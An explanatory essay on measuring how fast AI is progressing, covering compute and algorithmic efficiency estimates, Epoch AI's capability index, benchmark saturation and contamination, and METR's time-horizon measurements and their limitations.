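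Estimates also often rest on only a handful of models, because a common method is to pick a level of capability and track how much compute the models that reach it have needed over time. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a full year, that would be a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. Fitting a formula to many models avoids such absurd results, but it assumes, among other things, that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

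Better data probably explain much of the measured gain. Developers now filter their training text heavily and often use a larger model to write some of it or to teach a smaller model. DistilBERT, an early model taught this way by a larger one, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so a student that looks thirty times more efficient may have needed more compute in total.

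### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of the efficiency gains by removing improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measuring how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. All the improvements they tested, including the switch to the transformer, gave a combined gain of only 7.9-fold at this small scale. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so combining separate findings from the literature overstates progress.

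They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the word-by-word networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at modest performance to 29-fold at better performance, and reached 352-fold when extrapolated to 2023 training budgets. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 rule for enlarging models and their training data at the same rate, gave a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they counted gave 2.6-fold.

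Together these raised efficiency about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling contributed 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Using two ideas at ever larger scale can therefore raise efficiency steadily without any increase in the rate of invention.

The measured pace also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all share one efficient design. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

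These results depend on extrapolating the LSTM trend across a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute, from models with at most 29 million parameters. The researchers also did no experiments on training data, which may be why their total is 6.5 times smaller than that of Ho and colleagues.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, avoids some of these problems because its hardware and goal stay the same. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a set of web text as fast as they can. The starting point is the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Anyone can inspect the code behind each record.

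According to METR, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speed-up in 22 months, or about 6.5-fold a year.

METR, with help from Claude Code, classified each record by how original the idea was and where it came from. Relatively shallow changes, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a schedule, made training about 21 times faster. Ideas imported directly from papers or libraries made it 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing ideas 3 times, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6 times. One of these inventions, an improved training method called Muon, was later used to train large Chinese models such as Kimi K2.

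Early contestants were therefore mostly catching up with published research, so the contest exaggerates the field's pace. METR cites two analyses that start from OpenAI's original training of GPT-2 in 2019. Both find that the compute needed fell by a factor of only about 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

The official history credits AI agents with four of the 77 records, or about 5%, all from late 2025 or early 2026 and all shared with a human. METR rated none of the four as deep ideas. One agent, Station, found that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR compares the agents' contributions to those people were making at the time, but the history doesn't record how many failed attempts came first or how much the humans guided the agents. Tricks that work for such a small model may fail on a large one.

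### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two trends by multiplying them:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in efficiency

If training compute grows fivefold and each operation becomes three times as useful every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 2.6 billion-fold (15^8) over eight years. The table repeats this calculation with other estimates of efficiency growth. All the calculations use fivefold annual growth in compute and extend the efficiency rate over the full eight years, although most of the studies measured other periods.

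| Efficiency estimate | Gain a year | Stated range | Effective compute, growth a year | Over eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain in efficiency | 1 | – | 5 | 390,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | – | 10.5 | 150 million |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 1.5 to 64, with updated data | 15 | 2.6 billion |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2 to 40 | 15 | 2.6 billion |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 2 to 50 | 30 | 660 billion |
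| Epoch AI newsletter's guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 50 | 39 trillion |
| Scher | 20 | 2 to 200 | 100 | 10 quadrillion |

The lowest and highest published efficiency estimates give totals for effective compute that differ by a factor of nearly 70 million. The corresponding doubling times are much closer, at about three and a half months for the lowest estimate and just under two months for the highest. A claim that models have billions or trillions of times more effective compute than in 2017 is not very informative unless it includes the efficiency estimate used.

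AI's effective compute has grown roughly two to seven times as fast as older computing. Under Moore's law, hardware performance doubled about every two years. Ho and colleagues report that better algorithms in other fields of computing have often had the effect of another doubling every one to two years, which brings the total to 1 to 1.5 doublings a year. For AI, the estimates in the table that include efficiency gains imply 3.4 to 6.6 doublings a year. The speed-up is large but less than tenfold, and much of it came from spending more money.

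If Gundlach and colleagues are right that gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on scale, a slowdown in the growth of training compute would slow those gains too.

### Why more input can bring little more progress

Under a scaling law, each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the inputs again. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the part of the loss that training can remove shrank in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.093, so ten times the compute removes about 19% of that part. If the same rule held for the largest models, the 10,000-fold increase in compute since 2020 would have removed about 58%. Epoch AI's combined measure of model capability has similarly risen by a roughly constant number of points a year since late 2024 while compute has multiplied.

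This is weaker evidence against rapid progress than it looks, because a small fall in loss can make a big practical difference. A model that makes slightly fewer errors at each step may be able to finish a long task that it used to fail. Inputs alone can't show how often that happens.

Individual models also show that more input doesn't guarantee a better result. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic had better algorithms.

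Spending reflects what investors expect, and they can be wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which makes it less likely that the new data centres will stand idle. But tokens are also an input, and an agent uses them whether or not it succeeds at its task.

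## Benchmark scores and combined capability indices

Benchmarks are the usual way to measure how much all this computing power and money has improved AI models. Models earn credit only for correct answers, so benchmark scores are a better guide to capability than a count of chips. They are limited as a measure of pace because benchmarks soon become too easy.

### Why a single benchmark can't show a long trend

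SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, came out in May 2019 as a harder successor to GLUE. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that models passed the human level on it within 18 months. The GPQA science questions came out in November 2023, and by 2025 the best models were outscoring experts on them. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. After that, the best models all score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

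The same problem exists at the bottom of the scale. GPT-2 was much more capable than its predecessor, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The real range of scores is also often narrower than 0% to 100%. Guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and errors in a benchmark's answer key can make a perfect score impossible.

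A graph of scores on one benchmark therefore tends to be flat, then steep, then flat again, even if the models improve at a constant pace. A reader who saw only part of the graph would mistake the steep section for a breakthrough or the final flat section for a halt in AI progress. Measuring how quickly successive benchmarks saturate doesn't solve the problem, because the newer ones may cover a narrower range of difficulty.

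### One scale for models and benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the source of the estimate of sixfold efficiency gains, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible pairings but enough to connect the models. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. Examiners use a similar method, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different papers.

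The method assumes that a single number can describe each model's capability, and it predicts scores with a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. The search doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method assumes no trend over time.

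Epoch AI applies this approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new scores arrive. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and scores other models relative to those two. Anthropic has its own version that includes many internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. GPT-5's capability is 150, so C − D is 4.6, and 4.6 × 0.21 is about 0.97. Its expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.97)), or 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so GPT-5's expected score is 59%. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 more on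 WeirdML.

The formula also shows how quickly a steep benchmark can saturate. It gives expected ARC-AGI scores of 2% for GPT-4 (March 2023), 14% for o1-mini (September 2024), 72% for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 97% for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). These are values from the fitted curve, not recorded results. ARC-AGI came out in 2019, so it was almost five years old before it could distinguish well between the leading models, and less than two years later it was nearly saturated.

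A single score can't capture everything about a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and lower on GeoBench, which relies on images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. But the predictions were fairly accurate on most benchmarks with plenty of data.

### The trend in the index

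Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that ECI scores have been rising faster. It covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 but bases the trend on the 17 that set a new record. Epoch AI fitted a line with a single bend and tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend. In the best fit, the bend falls on 8 April 2024, and the record score rises by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

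That is a speed-up factor of 1.85, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024, before the first reasoning model came out in September 2024. The early date may be a side effect of the method. If capability jumped suddenly that September, a continuous trend line would have to start bending earlier to fit the later scores.

In a later analysis using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines for models with and without reasoning training. The record for models without it rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. The record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since o1-mini. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the other, which equals about nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

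| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed by definition |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
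| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The two analyses give different rates partly because the first divides the models by date and the second by type. Dividing by date means that the months after April 2024 include the jump to reasoning models as well as their steady progress.

The two analyses also start at different points. In the first, the record rose from 109 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year, which is close to the recent pace. The record then barely moved for almost a year, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 8 July 2026 refers to GPT-4's "record run" at the top of the index. The later analysis leaves out models from before 2023, so its baseline starts at GPT-4's high score and includes the whole slow period that followed. Part of the apparent acceleration could therefore be a return to an earlier pace. The evidence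 for this is thin, because few benchmark scores exist for the early models and the interval for GLaM runs from 89 to 116.

The index shows no further acceleration in 2026. The record score rose by 7.4 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. No model released by mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, but the record went unbroken for longer in early 2025.

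The ECI can't show how fast AI progressed over the whole period from 2017 to 2025, because the analysts who tried to extend it backwards found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020. For the years it does cover, it suggests that AI progress became roughly twice as fast as it had been shortly before. Fitting a century of technological change into a decade would require a tenfold speedup, measured against the historical pace of technology rather than the recent pace of AI.

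### Testing for acceleration on unseen data

Noisy data sometimes appears to show an acceleration by chance. Ho and colleagues found a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024 when they applied their method to real benchmark scores. But when they applied it to artificial data with no acceleration, they still detected one 38% of the time on average.

A stricter test is to see which curve best predicts data it wasn't fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) does this for four measures. One is the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. Another is the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Epoch AI built the other two, an index of mathematical ability based on several tests and an index based on results from WeirdML V2, a newer version of WeirdML.

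They fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | Constant pace, with one change of slope if the data support it |
| Log-augmented line | Pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
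| Power law | Pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Pace multiplies by the same number each year |
| Hyperbolic | Pace rises without limit as a particular date approaches |

The procedure, called expanding-window cross-validation, imitates real forecasting. For the ECI, the analysts first fitted every curve to data up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with the scores that followed. They then added one data point at a time, refitting the curves and making new predictions, until they ran out of data. They had chosen in advance to judge the curves mainly by their average error over the next six months. They also checked whether the ranking of the curves changed when they removed single data points or short stretches of data.

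Three of the measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index) showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across them, the approach that separated reasoning models from the others performed best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The result held whether the analysts used only record-setting models, all the main releases from three leading companies, or either of two versions with daily data.

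Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the test can't establish a precise growth rate. The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts, because the reasoning split implies that the pace changed once and has been steady since, while an exponential or hyperbolic curve implies that it will keep rising. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that companies made within a few months of one another, including using much more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer.

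WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But the WeirdML V2 data covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately trained their models in these fields, where a computer can check answers and so provide the scores that reinforcement learning needs. For example, a computer can run tests on a program, but it has no comparable way to check a history essay or advice to a grieving friend. Progress on tasks that can't be checked this way may not have sped up as much, or at all.

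### Equal steps on a scale and equal steps in ability

Saying that progress is twice as fast requires a scale on which every step is the same size. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as such a scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It also cautions that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index.

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that the size of these steps comes from the formula rather than the models. On every benchmark, the logistic curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. If different benchmarks can have curves of different shapes, the scores still show which models are better, but not by how much. He compares the ECI to IQ, for which it makes little sense to ask whether going from 85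 to 100 is the same gain in intelligence as going from 130 to 145.

This uncertainty affects the speed-up factor. The reasoning models begin at roughly 137 points, and scores rose by 14 points a year from there, compared with 6 earlier. If each point above 137 represents half as much ability as a point below it, those 14 points are equivalent to 7, and the factor falls to just over 1. If each represents twice as much, the factor is nearly 5.

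The choice of scale can make the same improvement look ordinary or enormous. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher on the ECI than Opus 4.5, which is about four months of progress at the recent pace. Its time horizon was 719 minutes, compared with 293 for Opus 4.5. If ability is proportional to minutes, this one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds that absurd and concludes that minutes shouldn't be treated as units of ability. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so the same progress can appear linear on the ECI and exponential in minutes.

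People's impressions don't match the index well either. Ho and colleagues estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was more than 1.5 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest either that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, or that their estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable. Lewis thinks there was never a good reason to expect the index to track how impressive a model seems.

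Some rescalings are more plausible than others. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about as well. Lewis accepts that such a switch would not alter the broad picture much. His more serious objection is to the choice of benchmarks in the index.

### A possible artefact in the 2024 acceleration

The ECI and the time horizon both appear to speed up in 2024, but Lewis argues that the two measures may share a flaw, in which case they would not independently confirm each other. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, where reasoning models are strongest. Adding them could have shifted the meaning of "general capability" towards the strengths of the newest models. He also found that benchmarks from 2024 or later had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on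 average, as older ones.

METR's measure also combines different sets of tasks. The shortest tasks, about a quarter of the total, come from a different set than most of the longer ones. The apparent acceleration begins roughly where models finish the short tasks and move on to the long ones. If small differences in ability have a larger effect on success at long tasks, steady progress would look faster from that point on. WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark and shows no acceleration, which also fits this explanation.

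However, the ECI formula corrects for steepness. A given rise in score adds fewer ECI points on a steep benchmark, as the ARC-AGI and WeirdML example shows. If the estimated slopes are right, steeper benchmarks alone won't create an acceleration. The older benchmarks may also look less steep only because most of the tested models are recent and score near the maximum on them. Lewis acknowledges both possibilities and calls his evidence "far from conclusive".

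The correction for steepness can't fix a change in subject matter. One way to check for such a change is to calculate the index with only older or only newer benchmarks. Lewis didn't try this because he thought the remaining data would be too sparse for a negative result to mean much. Ho and colleagues recalculated their results 100 times with random sets of benchmarks removed, and the overall pace hardly changed. But random removal leaves the same mix of subjects on average, and they tested the overall pace rather than the acceleration.

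Changes in the choice of benchmarks can't affect results on a fixed test. OpenAI gave o1 and GPT-4o the same mathematics contest, and o1 solved about six times as many problems. The jump in mathematics in 2024 was therefore real, but the evidence that AI in general began improving twice as fast is much weaker.

### Contamination and training towards tests

Scores can also rise without a matching rise in ability. Contamination happens when benchmark questions end up in a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers collect much of that data from the web, where many benchmarks are public, so this can happen by accident. Esposito and Zhang cite documented cases involving GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. They argue that contamination affects easy questions most, because specialists often write the hard ones under controlled conditions and fewer copies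 circulate.

A developer can also train a model on problems that resemble a benchmark, or publish only its best results. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards to limit the effect of selective reporting, but it can't prevent developers from training towards a test. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind the best closed ones than their scores suggest.

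Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such training by comparing two groups of benchmarks from 2024 or later. One group contained nine benchmarks that at least one major developer had used to publicise a model, and the other contained ten that none had used this way. Models appeared more capable on the publicised benchmarks, but only by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap of similar size.

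This is mildly reassuring, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and a company can train towards a test without publishing its score. The comparison measures how much scores are inflated, but not whether the inflation is growing. If every model's score were too high by the same amount, the measured pace of progress would still be correct. The pace would be overstated only if newer models gained more from this kind of training than older ones did, which is plausible because developers now use much more reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

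New, secret questions are a remedy only if they are hard enough to separate the best models. Esposito and Zhang expect such questions to become increasingly expensive because few people can write them and check the answers, but they assume this rising cost in their economic model rather than measuring it. If they are right, the leading models will be the hardest to measure accurately.

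## The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures AI progress in human working time instead of the arbitrary points of an index. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements, explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not how long the model itself works.

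METR doesn't count a collection of short tasks as one long task. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people could finish them in an hour by each solving one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for a computer), take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes about 56 minutes. One of the long tasks, making a program for testing trading strategies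 run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR recorded more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the length is 60 minutes (the square root of 30 × 120), whereas the ordinary average is 75. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times.

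Next, each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Some tasks have a continuous score, such as how fast the finished code runs. For those, METR set a pass mark that represents human performance.

Finally, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same form as the one behind the ECI, but the difficulty of a task is based on how long it takes humans instead of on the models' scores.

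OpenAI's o3, for example, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes in the original study. Models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If o3's was five times shorter, or 22 minutes, then β is about 0.86. For a 10-minute task, ln 110 − ln 10 is 2.4, and multiplying by 0.86 gives 2.07, so the chance of success is 89%. For an eight-hour task, the same calculation gives 22%.

These percentages are averages over tasks that vary a lot in difficulty for AI. METR, which put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When a model fails a task near its 50% horizon, a second attempt will therefore often fail too.

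Many employers would want a success rate much higher than 50%, or even 80%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

### From seven months to about four

In the original study, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. It doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affected the measured pace.

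Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed attempts to see what had improved. In 12 of the 31 sampled failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, the model kept repeating an action that had already failed. The reasoning model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, but it gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. o1's failures were on harder tasks, since it could already do more of the easy ones.

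In January 2026 METR released new estimates, *Time Horizon 1.1*, using a larger set of 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take at least eight hours, up from 14 in the old set. The doubling time since 2019 is 196 days, the same as on the old tasks when the recent models are included. It is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Doubling times are easier to compare as yearly growth:

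growth a year = 2^(365 ÷ doubling time in days)

A doubling time of exactly seven months, or 212 days, means 3.3-fold growth a year.

| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

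The estimates for the whole period are a poor baseline for calculating a speed-up because they include the recent years. Task length rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, in March 2023. That is a little under seven doublings in four years, or one about every 220 days. Progress has been 1.7 times as fast as that since 2023 and 2.5 times as fast since 2024.

Those factors are close to the 1.85 that Epoch AI found with the ECI, and far below ten. Like that figure, they compare AI only with earlier AI.

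### Running out of long tasks

The latest models are the hardest to measure. The table gives horizons on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
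| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

(METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, so its later figures for the older models differ slightly from these.)

The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom. A 50% horizon is easy to locate when a model passes most of the shorter tasks and fails most of the longer ones. If the model passes nearly all of them, its horizon is longer than most of the tasks, and the estimate depends on a handful of failures. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

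Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26. If those estimates are too high, the newest models' horizons are too long, while GPT-4's is hardly affected because it depends on tasks that take minutes. Progress would then look faster than it was.

Even so, the models improved faster than Cotra, an experienced forecaster, expected. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast "much too conservative", though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

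### The update of November 2026

METR extended its tests on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter most for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. They use a new scale called the MCI alongside the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

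*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from The Information that the best models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of these models. At that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year, doubling about twice as fast as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

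Kwa and colleagues calculated in 2025 that horizons would pass a working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A model with a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 would need about two more doublings to reach that length, which would take until mid-2027 at the recent pace. However, part of the apparent jump from 12 hours to 40 could come from differences between the old and new tasks.

The models did much worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised, and welcomed the move towards more creative tests.

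These failures matter for MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast because the research that AI would have to take over includes deciding what to study and judging whether an answer is good. A model that can do a week of programming but can't design a useful experiment would speed up only part of that work.

### Software tasks with clear answers

The most common objection to the time horizon is that nearly all the tasks involve software. METR replies that it has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a ten-hour horizon in programming might therefore have a horizon of a few minutes in some other job. This evidence supports the pace of growth much better than it supports any particular number of hours.

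The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI systems struggle with simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, and that other tasks would take people an extremely long time but AI very little.

Its other criticism, that a program can score all of the original tasks, matters more for measuring the pace of progress. The time horizon therefore shares the ECI's bias towards work with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best. METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work, where success often depends on other people and no program can score it.

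Kwa and colleagues tried to test for this. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was new or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. Even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, so the comparison doesn't show how fast models improve at work that a program can't score.

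Maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into a shared codebase, may reject code that passes every test. It might fix a bug but lack documentation or duplicate something elsewhere in the program. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Time horizons therefore overstate how much finished work an agent can deliver. The measured pace of progress would also be wrong if the share of unmergeable code rose or fell over time, and a single comparison can't show whether it did.

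How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the job. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming problems to contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours, but might take someone who knows the code well only 10 or 20 minutes.

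This difference could explain some of the gap that *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found between METR's chart and the experience of AI companies. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work, Naam calculated that extrapolations of METR's chart gave 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the companies timed tasks by their own experienced staff, a gap of 5 to 18 times would be unsurprising. Naam's comparison also uses horizons estimated from ECI scores, not measured directly by METR.

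Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Familiarity with the code can't easily explain the slower growth, because it should shorten every horizon by about the same proportion, which wouldn't change the growth rate. Four months is a short period, but this is some of the most direct evidence that AI is progressing more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks.

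Another way to check would be to time developers with and without AI help. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that this has become difficult because many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once.

### How much the choice of tasks and formula matters

The estimated growth in time horizons became faster when METR changed the tasks. On the original tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, or 4.6-fold growth a year. With the revised tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, it was 131 days, or 7-fold growth a year, for a largely overlapping group of models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no strict rule for choosing them.

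Errors in the human times affect the trend less. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for failed human attempts, tasks with only a few attempts and tasks where no human had succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

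If every human time in the study were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would also be twice as long, and the doubling time would be the same. Only a percentage error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler noted that METR may have introduced such an error by assigning stronger people to the harder tasks, but couldn't test this without more data.

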